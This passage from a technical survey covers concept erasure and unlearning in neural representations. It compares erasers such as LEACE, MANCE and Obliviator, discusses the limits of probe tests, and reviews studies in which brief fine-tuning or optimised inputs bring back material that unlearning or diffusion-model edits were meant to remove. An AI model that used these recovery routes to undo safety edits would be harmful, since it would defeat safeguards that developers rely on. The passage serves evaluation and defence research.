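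Rassouli and Gündüz's proof of this starts from the fact that, for a given x, A is normally distributed around αx + β with a variance σ² that doesn't depend on x. Here α is not zero, because ρ isn't. Given an output z, the distribution of A is therefore a mixture of such bell curves, with weights given by the distribution of X for that output. Perfect erasure requires the mixture to be the same for any two outputs z₁ and z₂. The Fourier transform, which breaks a distribution into waves of different frequencies ω, turns this requirement into

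e^(−σ²ω²/2) · [F₁(αω) − F₂(αω)] = 0 for every ω

where F₁ and F₂ are the transforms of the distributions of X given z₁ and z₂. The first factor is never zero, so F₁ and F₂ must be equal everywhere. A distribution is determined by its transform, so X has the same distribution whichever output appears, and the output carries no information about it.

This doesn't contradict Dvoretzky and colleagues, because their result covers finitely many groups, and here each of the infinitely many values of A is a group. If the aim is only to hide whether A is above its average, there are two groups, and a fixed function is enough. When both averages are zero, |X| has the same distribution in the two groups, because reversing the signs of A and X together leaves their joint distribution unchanged. But |X| still reveals something about how far A is from its average.

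The impossibility also applies only when leakage must be exactly zero. If X has standard deviation 1 and ρ is 0.5, the even-or-odd test on 10X keeps a full bit of information about X, and for every value of A the probability of each result is within 10⁻¹⁵⁰ of one half. No attacker could detect a leak this small, although the bit is also useless.

A map that also takes A as input can output the part of X that A doesn't predict, again without random numbers. If the correlation between X and A is ρ, this keeps −log₂|ρ| bits of information about X, which is 3.3 bits at a correlation of 0.1 and 0.15 bits at 0.9.

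With finite data, seeing the label can make erasure possible and still leave a need for randomness. Take again the two evenly distributed bits that agree three times in four, where no map of X alone can hide A and keep anything. A fixed function of both bits can hide A only by releasing a constant or by reporting whether the bits agree, and agreement says nothing about X. A randomised map does better, using three outputs:

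- When X is 0 and A is 1, it always outputs "zero".
- When X is 1 and A is 0, it always outputs "one".
- When the bits agree, it outputs "unclear" with probability 2/3, and otherwise names X correctly.

Whatever the value of A, "unclear" appears half the time and each of the other two outputs appears a quarter of the time. Those two outputs identify X with certainty, so the map keeps half a bit of information about X.

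The table shows when randomness is needed. In it, "average guarantee" means perfect erasure and "worst-case guarantee" means local differential privacy. Vectors of long texts technically belong in the second row, but their atoms are usually so small that the fifth row describes them better.

| Vectors and property | Does the map see the label? | Guarantee | Randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many vectors, each in one group, with matching probabilities | Either | Average | Optional |
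| Finitely many vectors, each in one group, without matching probabilities | Either | Average | Needed to keep the most information, and sometimes to keep any |
| Two vectors that both groups share in different proportions | No | Average | Useless |
| Two vectors that both groups share in different proportions | Yes | Average | Usually needed |
| Atomless vectors, finitely many groups | Either | Average | Optional |
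| Vector and property jointly normal and correlated | No | Average | Useless |
| Vector and property jointly normal and correlated | Yes | Average | Optional |
| Any | Either | Worst case | Needed |

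## How well erasure holds against nonlinear probes

When texts rarely share a vector, a fixed function can in principle hide gender from every probe. Whether the functions that researchers actually train come close to this is a question for experiments. Most experiments follow the same steps:

1. Fit the eraser on one part of the data, the training set.
2. Apply it to every vector, including a held-out test set.
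3. Train a new probe from scratch on the erased training vectors, and measure how accurately it predicts the property on the test set.
4. Subtract the majority rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. The difference is the leakage in percentage points.
5. Train other probes for a property that should survive, such as profession, on the original and the erased vectors. The drop in accuracy is the damage, and the surviving property is called a control.

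Erasure has to be tested with a new probe. Elazar and Goldberg found in 2018 that a newly trained classifier can still predict the property even when the adversary used in training does no better than guessing.

An eraser can always lower leakage by destroying more of the vector, so a fair comparison has to limit the damage. Many erasers work in rounds, each producing a new version of the vectors. Avitan and colleagues set a limit on damage and, for each eraser, report the version within that limit whose probe accuracy is closest to the majority rate.

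### The MANCE comparison

The July 2026 comparison covers 119 settings. Of these, 39 use text and test three properties in each of 13 language models, which have 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The properties are gender, with profession as the control; sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with answer preference as the control; and the safety of a response, with its helpfulness as the control. The other 80 settings use vectors that the image model CLIP computes from photographs of faces. They cover 40 attributes, such as smiling or wearing a hat. Each attribute is tested once with the five attributes most correlated with it as controls and once with the five least correlated.

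The table shows the text results for budgets of 1 and 3 points. "At chance" means within half a point of the majority rate. IGBP trains a nonlinear probe in each round and moves the vectors to that probe's decision boundary. MANCE+ applies LEACE before the MANCE steps, and MANCE++ applies both LEACE and CovMatch.

| Method | Leakage, 1-point budget | At chance, of settings within budget | Leakage, 3-point budget | At chance, of settings within budget |
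|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 7 of 38 | 13.8 | 7 of 39 |
| LEACE + CovMatch | 9.6 | 12 of 30 | 8.9 | 16 of 38 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 4 of 37 | 9.4 | 4 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 13 of 35 | 2.0 | 20 of 39 |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 | 23 of 38 | 1.0 | 25 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 32 of 37 |
| MANCE++ without the surface constraint | 5.7 | 7 of 20 | 9.8 | 11 of 30 |

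With 3 points of damage allowed, MANCE++ clearly does best. With only 1 point allowed, MANCE+ leaks slightly less, stays within that limit in more settings and reaches chance more often. The extra CovMatch step evidently uses up some of the allowed damage.

Average leakage includes only the settings that a method keeps within budget, so it should be read together with coverage, the number of those settings. In the last row, leakage rises from 5.7 to 9.8 points when the budget loosens because ten more settings, which are harder, come within budget. No setting gets worse, since every version that meets the tighter budget also meets the looser one.

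Avitan and colleagues give conflicting counts for Obliviator. In the results above, it stays within the 1-point budget in all 39 text settings, with an average leakage of 4.3 points. In another of their tables, it stays within budget in only 13, with no leakage. It also reached chance in exactly 13 settings, so the second table may omit the settings where it failed to.

The MANCE paper credits the method's success to keeping each edit close to the surface on which natural vectors lie. But the version without that constraint also lacks MANCE's limit on how far a step can move each vector, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the constraint from that of the limit.

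### Why gender is harder than sycophancy

The three text properties respond very differently to the same steps. The table shows by how many points, on average, the probe beat the majority rate. The figures for MANCE++ allow up to 5 points of damage.

| Property | After LEACE | After LEACE + CovMatch | After MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 13.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Safety | 22.2 | 11.5 | 0.2 |
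| Gender | 20.4 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

For sycophancy, once the groups have equal averages, the probe detects almost nothing except differences in spread. For gender, subtler differences remain, and removing them all also removes some information about profession, the control property, because gender and profession are correlated.

The results depend most on how much damage is allowed. MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance in 3 of the 13 language models with a budget of 1 point of damage, and in 12 with a budget of 5 points. Obliviator did so in none at either budget. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, MANCE++ left 21.5 points of leakage at the 1-point budget and 0.8 at the 3-point budget. IGBP left only 4.1 points for the same model at the 1-point budget, so the overall ranking doesn't hold in every setting.

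The conflict between property and controls is even clearer in the image results. With uncorrelated controls, MANCE++ stayed within a 3-point budget for all 40 attributes and brought 39 to chance. With correlated controls, it stayed within budget for 34 and brought 28 to chance. Obliviator reached chance on every attribute where it stayed within budget, but there were only 29 of these with uncorrelated controls and 15 with correlated ones.

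The attribute "male" is the extreme case. MANCE++ erased it completely when the controls were features such as narrow eyes and pale skin. With controls such as lipstick, heavy make-up and the absence of a beard, the probe stayed 37.3 points above guessing at the 3-point and 5-point budgets, the same as after LEACE. The correlation between "male" and lipstick has a magnitude of about 0.8. If both were evenly split, guessing sex from lipstick alone would be correct 90 per cent of the time, so no eraser can hide sex in such data while leaving all those controls readable.

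### Trade-off curves and conflicting rankings

Another way to compare erasers is to plot task accuracy against the property probe's accuracy. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* does this for the biographies and two collections of tweets. On BERT vectors, Obliviator kept more task accuracy than its competitors at every level of probe accuracy. Without task labels, the best competing methods could lower the probe's accuracy only to 8 to 12 points above guessing, depending on the dataset. On vectors from a BERT model trained for the task before erasure, the limit was 12 to 14 points above guessing.

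Obliviator's curves reach chance because the researchers kept erasing until their probes came close to guessing. The task accuracy left at that point is more informative, and it depended on whether Obliviator could use task labels. With labels, task accuracy fell little on the tweets. On the biographies, it fell much more without labels than with them. Obliviator also did better on vectors from newer models than on BERT's, and worse when the researchers made the property correlate with the task label in the sample.

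The October 2026 paper by Simai and colleagues adds the conditional autoencoder to this comparison. The table shows profession accuracy at similar levels of gender accuracy. Guessing gender would be right 53.7 per cent of the time. All figures are approximate percentages.

| Model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 74 | 56 to 61 |
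| GPT-2 | 58 | 70 | 56 to 65 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57 | 76 | 50 to 70 |
| LLaMA 1B | 63 | 81 | 66 to 74 |

On BERT, the lower Obliviator figure is for the version without task labels, and the higher one is for the version with them. The autoencoder did better than both without using task labels. On one tweet task, it only matched the Obliviator version with task labels.

The damage budget explains most of the difference between these results and the MANCE comparison, in which Obliviator brought gender to chance in none of the 13 language models at the 1-point and 5-point budgets. Profession accuracy is 80.5 per cent on unedited BERT vectors, and it had fallen by about 20 to 25 points by the time Obliviator had nearly erased gender. That is far more than the 10 points in the largest budget Avitan and colleagues allowed. The autoencoder lost about 6 points on BERT and 9 on DeepSeek, so it would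 also have exceeded the 5-point budget.

The papers also disagree about how much task accuracy Obliviator loses. Its developers describe the loss on DeepSeek vectors as mild when the method has task labels. Simai and colleagues found that when Obliviator reduced probe accuracy on the erased property to near chance, its best task accuracy was about 15 points below that of unedited vectors.

Differences in the data probably contribute to the conflict. Avitan and colleagues fitted each eraser to 7,200 texts. Simai and colleagues processed 16,384 vectors in a single batch, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* uses a version of the biographies with about 260,000 training examples. A small sample may hurt methods such as Obliviator more, because they have to estimate statistical dependence from it. Task labels also matter, and the MANCE paper's description of its baselines doesn't specify whether Obliviator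 had them.

The outputs also differ in size. The autoencoder compresses every vector to 512 numbers, Obliviator sets its own number of dimensions, and MANCE keeps the original dimensions, between 896 and 5,376 for the language models. Compression can remove a great deal of information that the damage scores don't reflect because no control measures it. Compression can also make the property easier for a probe to find, since a network with few training examples generally learns more easily from 512 inputs than from 5,376.

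Simai and colleagues present their autoencoder as the state of the art, and Avitan and colleagues present MANCE as the same. Neither paper includes the other's method among its baselines, so it is unclear which works better.

### What a probe at chance shows

MANCE's main test probe is a two-layer network with 128 hidden units, trained for at most 200 steps. The probe that guides the erasure has 512 hidden units and trains for 800 steps each time. The final test therefore uses a weaker probe than the one the eraser has already learned to defeat.

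This probe can miss information about gender. On Gemma-3-12B, its accuracy at predicting gender was 53.9 per cent after LEACE, exactly the majority rate, but 60.6 per cent after CovMatch had deleted two more directions from the same vectors. The CovMatch vectors are computed from the LEACE output, so by the data processing inequality they can't contain more information about gender. The probe must therefore have missed a signal in the LEACE output. Its accuracy after MANCE++ was also 53.9 per cent on this model, but that score alone doesn't establish that the information is gone.

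Avitan and colleagues also evaluated every round of editing on the test set and reported the round closest to chance. They used the separate validation set only to decide when to stop training the probes. MANCE runs for 60 rounds, so the best result may be partly luck. With 2,400 test texts, the standard error of an accuracy near 50 per cent is about 1 point. If a probe's true advantage over guessing stayed at 2 points and the errors in different rounds were independent, there would be a 98 per cent chance that at least one round landed within half a point of chance. The real errors are correlated because every round uses the same test texts, so the effect is smaller. Choosing the best round this way can't explain the gap of more than 18 points between LEACE and MANCE++, but it makes the difference between 0.0 and 1 or 2 points unreliable.

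As with MANCE, Simai and colleagues chose their best result afterwards. They trained their model from five random starting points and reported the one with the best trade-off. Their leakage test was stricter, though, because they trained a probe with five hidden layers three times on each set of vectors and kept the highest accuracy.

Accuracy can miss information that a probe has found. Very few of the faces belong to bald people, so a probe could learn that some are ten times more likely to be bald than others and still get the highest accuracy by answering "not bald" every time. This may be why even LEACE counted as reaching chance for 16 of the 40 image attributes.

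Averages can also hide leakage when positive and negative values cancel out. At the 5-point budget with uncorrelated controls, Obliviator's leakage on images averaged −0.4 points, but it was −12 points for the attribute "attractive". If about half the faces have that label, the probe was right about 39 per cent of the time, and reversing its answers would make it right about 61 per cent of the time.

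### Usable information

The idea of usable information makes it possible to state what a failed probe proves. The 2020 paper that introduced it, *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begins with a family V of probes, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain size. The uncertainty that remains for this family is the lowest average loss that any of its members can achieve,

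H_V(A|Z) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(A|Z)

where f(A|Z) is the probability that the probe f gives to the true value of A. If the family includes every constant guess, the usable information is

I_V(Z→A) = H(A) − H_V(A|Z)

When V contains every possible function, the usable information is the ordinary mutual information, I(Z;A). A smaller family gives the same amount or less. In the evenly split four-cluster example, the usable information about gender is zero bits for linear probes and one full bit for a small neural network.

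An experiment doesn't measure even I_V, because training may not find the best probe in the family. If L is the average loss of the trained probe on new data, in bits, then

H(A) − L ≤ I_V(Z→A) ≤ I(Z;A)

A probe can therefore underestimate the leakage in two ways. The trained probe may be worse than the best one in its family, because it had too little data or training or a bad starting point. The Gemma-3-12B result is an example, since a network of this size can delete two directions in its first layer and then compute the same function as the successful probe. The property may also follow a pattern that no probe in the family can compute. A successful probe proves that Z leaks at least a certain amount, but if a probe fails, the leakage could still be anything up to H(A).

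LEACE and CovMatch delete directions, but the rounds of MANCE that follow only move vectors, each by up to a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours per round. These moves remove gender if they leave women's and men's vectors equally common everywhere. But they could also mix the two groups so finely that a probe with 128 hidden units can't separate them, while a larger network with more data could. The probe's accuracy would be the same in both cases, so it can't show whether gender was removed.

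### Other probes, more data and reversed maps

Simai and colleagues ran the most useful checks, testing their own erased vectors with other kinds of probe. A k-nearest-neighbour probe gives each vector the most common label among the vectors closest to it. A support vector machine with a radial kernel separates the labels with a smooth curved boundary. The table shows the probes' accuracy at predicting the erased property, in per cent.

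| Probe | Gender, biographies | Race, mention task | Race, sentiment task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | 53.7 | 50.1 | 63.1 |
| Four-layer network | 55.6 | 52.9 | 64.1 |
| Support vector machine | 54.3 | 56.0 | 63.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8 | 57.3 | 62.4 |

On the mention task, the network beats guessing by less than 3 points, while nearest neighbours beat guessing by 7. This raises the provable leakage from about 0.002 to 0.015 bits, which is still small. After INLP on word vectors, however, a small network recovered gender where a support vector machine failed, so networks are not reliably stronger or weaker than other probes.

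They also tested for dependence without training a probe, by computing HSIC between the erased vectors and the property on held-out data. They then shuffled the property labels 500 times, recomputing HSIC each time, and rejected independence if the real value exceeded about 95 per cent of the shuffled ones. When the variables are independent, this test should reject about once in 20 tries. The table shows how often it rejected independence in 20 separate samples.

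| Vectors | 1,000 texts | 2,000 texts | 5,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT, either task | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Erased, mention task | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Erased, sentiment task | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The autoencoder removed most of the dependence. HSIC fell by a factor of at least 84 on the mention task and 67 on the sentiment task. But the erased vectors still depend on the property, and a study with 1,000 texts would not have detected the remaining dependence.

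Probe tests need large samples to detect small advantages over chance. If guessing is right half the time, a probe with an advantage of δ needs about 1/δ² test examples to score two standard errors above chance. That means 2,500 examples for an advantage of 2 percentage points and 40,000 for half a point. The image tests in the MANCE comparison used 300 photographs for each attribute, enough to detect an advantage of about 6 points.

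Another experiment by Simai and colleagues shows how much an attacker can gain by knowing the map. They used several methods to steer a language model's vectors away from toxicity, then trained new probes to tell which prompts had been toxic. A probe on the untouched vectors was right 86.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. After MiMiC, a method that matches averages and covariances, accuracy fell to 71.3 per cent, the lowest of the methods tested. But MiMiC's map is reversible, and when they undid it and trained another probe, accuracy rose to 84.9 per cent. Undoing the map added no information about toxicity, so most of the earlier drop in accuracy was due to the weakness of the probe.

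The vectors the autoencoder produced had no such inverse, and accuracy stayed at 77.1 per cent. The prompt's topic alone predicted toxicity with 71.4 per cent accuracy, so a method that preserves the topic can't reduce a good probe's accuracy much further.

### The missing test of randomised erasers

All the erasers in the MANCE comparison, and all those that Simai and colleagues compared, are deterministic, so these results can't show whether adding randomness would reduce leakage at the same level of damage.

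The tests of perfect erasure functions come closest to a fair comparison, since they used the same classifiers to compare a randomised map with LEACE, INLP, FaRM and KRaM. But they did not set the same limit on damage to the representation for every method, and they left out Obliviator, MANCE and the autoencoder. The randomised map also used an estimate of each group's distribution, so its lower leakage may come from that estimate rather than from the random draws.

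For vectors of long and varied texts, the theorem of Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz suggests that the best fixed function should do almost as well as the best randomised one. A large gap in an experiment would probably come from differences in how well each method had fitted the data. For frequency-weighted word vectors, which have large atoms, randomness itself could make a measurable difference.

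A fair experiment would apply both kinds of eraser to the same vectors, use validation data to choose a version of each under the same limit on damage, and test the results with several families of probe. It would store one random draw per text, then measure separately how much an attacker gains from repeated draws. The probes would still give only lower bounds on leakage for both kinds. An upper bound requires a proof, such as those for local differential privacy or for maps calculated from known group probabilities.

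## What happens when a model is fine-tuned after erasure

A proof of erasure covers the vectors that the network produced when someone fitted the eraser. Fine-tuning can change those vectors or open a route that avoids the eraser. How much it can bring back depends on what the person doing the training has:

1. They may have only the erased vectors, Z.
2. They may have the whole model and leave the eraser in place, but train the layers that compute X.
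3. They may have the whole model and remove the eraser, or use a path that carries the input past it.

### Training on released vectors

If Z is independent of A, the data processing inequality guarantees that no later training on Z alone can recover A. Combining Z with other data about the same items, such as a different model's vectors for the same X-rays, might still recover it.

LEACE doesn't meet the independence condition. He and colleagues applied it to vectors that four image models produced from face photographs, using 85 pairings of facial attributes. They scored each attacker by how often it ranked a random face with the attribute above a random face without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On new photographs, linear attackers scored between 0.538 and 0.554, while small neural networks trained on the erased vectors scored between 0.863 and 0.903. Anyone who receives such vectors can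 recover the attribute without access to the original model.

Adversarial removal can fail in the same way. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a network to recognise gender in photographs while an adversary tried to predict race from its last hidden layer. Without the adversary, a new classifier could predict race from that layer with 62.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 42.5 per cent for always guessing the most common race. Adversarial training lowered this to 53.3 per cent. They then trained another network to convert the erased vectors into the features that an ordinary race classifier computes, which raised accuracy to 59.4 per cent. The conversion used only the erased vectors, so they must still have contained the extra information.

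### Training the layers before the eraser

Leaving the eraser in the model gives much less protection if the layers before it can change. Suppose X has two coordinates. The first encodes gender, and the second is a standard normal variable independent of both gender and the first coordinate. The eraser sets the first coordinate to zero, which erases gender perfectly.

Someone now fine-tunes the whole model on a task for which gender is a useful clue, such as predicting occupations. The texts still contain hints of gender, so the earlier layers can still compute it. The eraser multiplies the first coordinate by zero, which also blocks the gradient there, so only changes to the second coordinate can lower the loss. Let A be 1 for women and 0 for men, and suppose training adds 2A to the second coordinate. Its average is now 2 among women and 0 among men. If the groups are equally large, a probe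 that guesses "woman" above 1 is right with probability

Φ(1) ≈ 84 per cent

and the leakage is about 0.49 bits. The eraser still sets the first coordinate to zero, but gender is no longer only there.

A randomised map fitted to the old distributions fails in the same way. The coin-flipping map, which sends b to z₁, c to z₂ and a to either at random, hides the group only while group 0 has the vector a and group 1 is split evenly between b and c. If fine-tuning gives everyone in group 1 the vector b, all of group 1 and half of group 0 receive z₁. A probe that guesses group 1 for z₁ and group 0 for z₂ is then right 75 per cent of the time. If fine-tuning also moves group 0 from a to c, the probe is always right.

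The simplest remedy is to freeze every layer before the eraser and train only the later ones. The trained layers then receive only Z as input, so perfect erasure still holds for texts like those used to fit the eraser. Freezing doesn't help if the new texts are different, since an eraser that balances the groups in biographies may not balance them in product reviews. One can also refit the eraser after fine-tuning, but this will reduce performance on the task if the later layers have learned to use the property.

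### Why a fixed noise layer keeps its bound

A fixed layer that clips its input and adds noise keeps its differential privacy bound no matter what the earlier layers learn. The bound covers every pair of vectors that could enter the layer, so it still holds when fine-tuning changes which vectors are common.

Suppose the layer clips each vector so that its absolute values add up to at most 1, then adds Laplace noise with scale 2 to each coordinate. This gives ε = 1, so the limit for a gender probe is again 73 per cent when the groups are equally large. Fine-tuning might devote the whole vector to gender by sending every woman to (1, 0, 0, …) and every man to (−1, 0, 0, …). Even then, the best probe would be right with probability

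1 − ½ e^(−1/2) ≈ 70 per cent

This protection holds only if no other path carries the input around the layer and the clipping limit and noise scale stay fixed during fine-tuning. A layer that learns how much noise to add, as in NVDP, could learn to add almost none. The bound also applies to each release separately, so a model that outputs a noisy vector for every word uses up its privacy budget faster.

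A direct test of these arguments would leave an eraser in place, fine-tune the layers before it, and train new probes on its output. None of the studies below does this with linear, learned or randomised erasers, or with noise layers. One applies a linear projection before fine-tuning but measures unequal accuracy rather than what a probe can recover. Most of the others edit a model's weights, so they provide only indirect evidence about erasure maps.

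### Debiased models and biased data

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether reducing a model's gender associations before fine-tuning makes the final classifier fairer. They used the language model RoBERTa and the biographies with pronouns removed. They applied a method called SentDebias to remove bias directions from the word embeddings, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed a gender direction. They varied the strength of this edit, up to 50 times the standard amount.

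The edit weakened RoBERTa's associations between pronouns and occupations. But after three passes of fine-tuning on the biographies, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used male pronouns as one whose biography had used female pronouns. Across occupations, these gender gaps with the strongest edit had a correlation of 0.96 with the gaps without any edit.

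Most of the disparity evidently came from the biographies used for fine-tuning, so it does not prove that gender survived the projection. Steed and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of RoBERTa that started from random weights and therefore had no previously learned gender information to recover. Its gaps correlated at 0.93 with those of the ordinary pre-trained model. A 10 per cent increase in the share of female pronouns within an occupation went with a 6.5 per cent increase in women's accuracy relative to men's. However, simply balancing the pronouns within each occupation hardly changed the pre-trained model's gaps.

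Fine-tuning can teach a model a disparity again even if erasure left no trace of the property, so a disparity after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the erasure was incomplete.

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports a more favourable result. The researchers first trained a language model to reduce bias on one or more tasks, then replaced the classification layer and fine-tuned the model on a new task without further mitigation. Some of the reduction in bias remained. The first stage trained the whole encoder, whereas SentDebias edited only the word embeddings, which may explain why the results differ.

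### Where a removed concept goes

The closest experimental parallel to the moved property is in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* by Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024). They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They ranked its neurons by how strongly each responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the same task.

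The performance measure is F1, which combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its answers that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. Pruning lowered F1 from 0.937 to 0.034. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and to 0.928 after eight.

The concept had also moved towards earlier layers. Before pruning, the last layer had the largest share of the neurons that responded strongly to place names, at 22 per cent. After retraining, its share had fallen to 9 per cent, while the share in layer 4, two layers earlier, had risen from 14 to 20 per cent. These shares are adjusted for the number of neurons left in each layer. Many of the neurons that took over the concept had already responded to similar words.

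Zeroing neurons resembles the eraser in the two-coordinate example, but the experiment shows less than the paper's title suggests. The retraining data labelled place names, so the model may have learned them again rather than recovered old knowledge. Removing half of the neurons also does much more damage than removing one concept. In another model, DistilGPT2, removing the neurons linked to place names lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The highest-ranked neurons were evidently not the ones most important to this model's performance.

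### Paths around the eraser

If the eraser runs as a separate step, anyone with the model's weights can delete it and use X directly. Merging the eraser into the next layer's weights makes it harder to spot, but the earlier layers still compute X. A shortcut connection can also carry the property past the eraser, and a new classifier can use an earlier layer's output as its input.

Song and Shmatikov measured how useful the earlier layers remain. They trained a five-layer network to recognise gender in photographs of 500 people, with an adversary that tried to identify the person from one chosen layer. They then attached a new classifier to each layer in turn and fine-tuned the resulting network to identify people, using a small set of photographs. The table shows results for moderate adversarial training. The last three columns give the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over a network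 trained from scratch on the same set.

| Layer facing the adversary | Change in gender accuracy | Gain from layer 1 | Gain from layer 3 | Gain from layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.7 | −6.4 | −1.7 | −3.9 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 0.7 | −1.4 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 4.5 |

Hiding identity at the last layer did not reduce gender accuracy, but it left the third layer a good starting point for identifying people. Hiding it at the first layer removed that advantage at all three layers in the table and lowered gender accuracy by 1.7 points. Stronger adversarial training at the first layer lowered gender accuracy by 45 points, from 98.8 per cent to about chance.

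An eraser also can't target properties that nobody thought to label. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, which gave an adversary no racial differences to learn from. New classifiers using the networks' last hidden layer could still distinguish four races with 61 to 62 per cent accuracy, almost as well as when the training photographs included all races.

### Relearning after unlearning

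Most recent work on fine-tuning after removal concerns unlearning, which edits a language model's weights so that it no longer produces certain texts or facts. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) compared methods for making a model forget news articles. They prompted the model with the start of an article and scored how closely its continuation matched the real one. The original model scored 56.3. After unlearning, they fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on a small part of the material it was supposed to forget.

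| Method | After unlearning | After brief fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 22.5 | 73.2 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| SURE | 0.0 | 39.5 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 |

PARS, the paper's own method, trains the model until probes on several of its layers fail to recover the material. It resisted relearning best here, although by less than the paper states. The text gives reductions relative to SAM of 61 per cent for article continuations and 19 per cent for questions about the news, but the reported scores work out to 35 and 10 per cent. On a second benchmark, about fictional authors, PARS started with a lower score than NPO, but both scored 20.4 after relearning.

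Their probes help explain why the material returned so quickly. They trained a new output layer on the vectors at each depth of the unlearned models, using four fifths of the questions or articles, and tested it on the rest. It often recovered more than the model's own output showed. A language model's final layer gives every possible next word a score, and adding the same amount to all the scores leaves the word probabilities unchanged. If moving the hidden vector in some direction only adds the same amount to every score, the output can't reveal what the vector carries in that direction. Unlearning can therefore remove information from the output while leaving it in the vector.

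However, fine-tuning must have taught GradDiff and SimNPO something new as well as uncovering what they had kept, because both ended well above the original model's 56.3. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) sets out a cleaner test, which uses fine-tuning data that doesn't contain the forgotten material and compares the result with a model trained without that material from the start. The model trained without the material should not produce it after harmless fine-tuning, but unlearned models tend to, and the paper attributes such failures to syntax.

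Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, show another way to tell recovery from new learning. They put the language model Yi-6B through 100 successive removal requests, each time training it to do worse on the chosen texts. Its accuracy fell from 78.9 to 9.1 per cent on the texts to forget, and from 65.5 to 6.2 per cent on texts it was supposed to keep. Brief fine-tuning on the texts to forget then raised accuracy on them to 80.0 per cent, which could be new learning. But accuracy on the texts to keep also recovered, to 65.0 per cent. Those texts weren't in the fine-tuning data, so that knowledge must have been in the weights throughout.

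With a learning rate six times as high, accuracy on both sets fell to zero and hardly recovered. Even before any relearning, the average displacement of the internal vectors from the original model's was about 12 in the recoverable case and 133 in the other, on a scale based on the two directions in which those vectors vary most. In the main experiments, forgetting was either reversible or came with a general collapse.

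Xu and colleagues found one apparent exception, a method that updates only the most influential weights. In one test, the method lowered accuracy on the texts to forget from 78.9 to 27.8 per cent, and relearning raised accuracy only to 31.5 per cent. But the relearning data was unrelated to the forgotten texts, which made this test easier to pass than the main experiments, where relearning from a tenth of the forgotten texts was enough to restore performance. The method also lowered accuracy on the texts to keep by 14 points, so the removal was not very selective.

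### Why recovery is fast

Fine-tuning can reverse unlearning partly because unlearning often barely changes what most of the network computes. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares the vectors that a model computes for the same input before and after unlearning. They stay very similar through the first two thirds of the layers and diverge sharply only near the end, so fine-tuning has to repair only the last layers.

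Fine-tuning on unrelated material can also undo an edit directly. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studies networks trained on logical clauses, in which researchers can identify the weights that encode each clause. After they erased one clause, training on others could bring it back. The paper tests whether this happens because almost any change to the weights makes the clause recognisable again or because training reverses the edit. The weights moved almost entirely along the line of the original edit, which supports the second explanation.

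*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how long a representation survives after a model stops showing the behaviour it supports. The researchers trained language models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon almost stopped using the deleted rules. To test whether the models could still process those rules, the researchers replaced part of a sequence with an equivalent that used a deleted rule. The internal vectors stayed nearly the same, and the models could still use the deleted rules to predict what came next. This ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

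Luo and colleagues explain the difference by two kinds of change in the weights. Training pushes the output steadily in one direction, so after t steps with learning rate η the weights have moved a distance proportional to ηt. The representations change through random variation between training steps, which partly cancels and grows only as η√t. The time needed to cover a fixed distance is therefore proportional to

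1/η for the behaviour, and 1/η² for the representation

When the learning rate is ten times lower, the behaviour takes ten times as long to disappear and its representation takes a hundred times as long. The measured times followed this pattern, and a model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one showed a similar delay. Fine-tuning that ends when the unwanted behaviour disappears will therefore usually leave its representation in place, and later training can use it again.

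### Steering away from a concept and destroying it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction for diffusion models, which generate images by starting with random noise and removing it in steps, guided by a text prompt. An edit can steer the model away from a concept when the prompt names it, or it can destroy the model's ability to draw the concept.

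They tested seven editing methods on ten kinds of object and three artistic styles. For four of the methods, the table shows how often, in per cent, a classifier recognised the supposedly erased concept. The last column shows how often it recognised unrelated concepts that the model should still be able to draw.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimised input | Finishing a partial image | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
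|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

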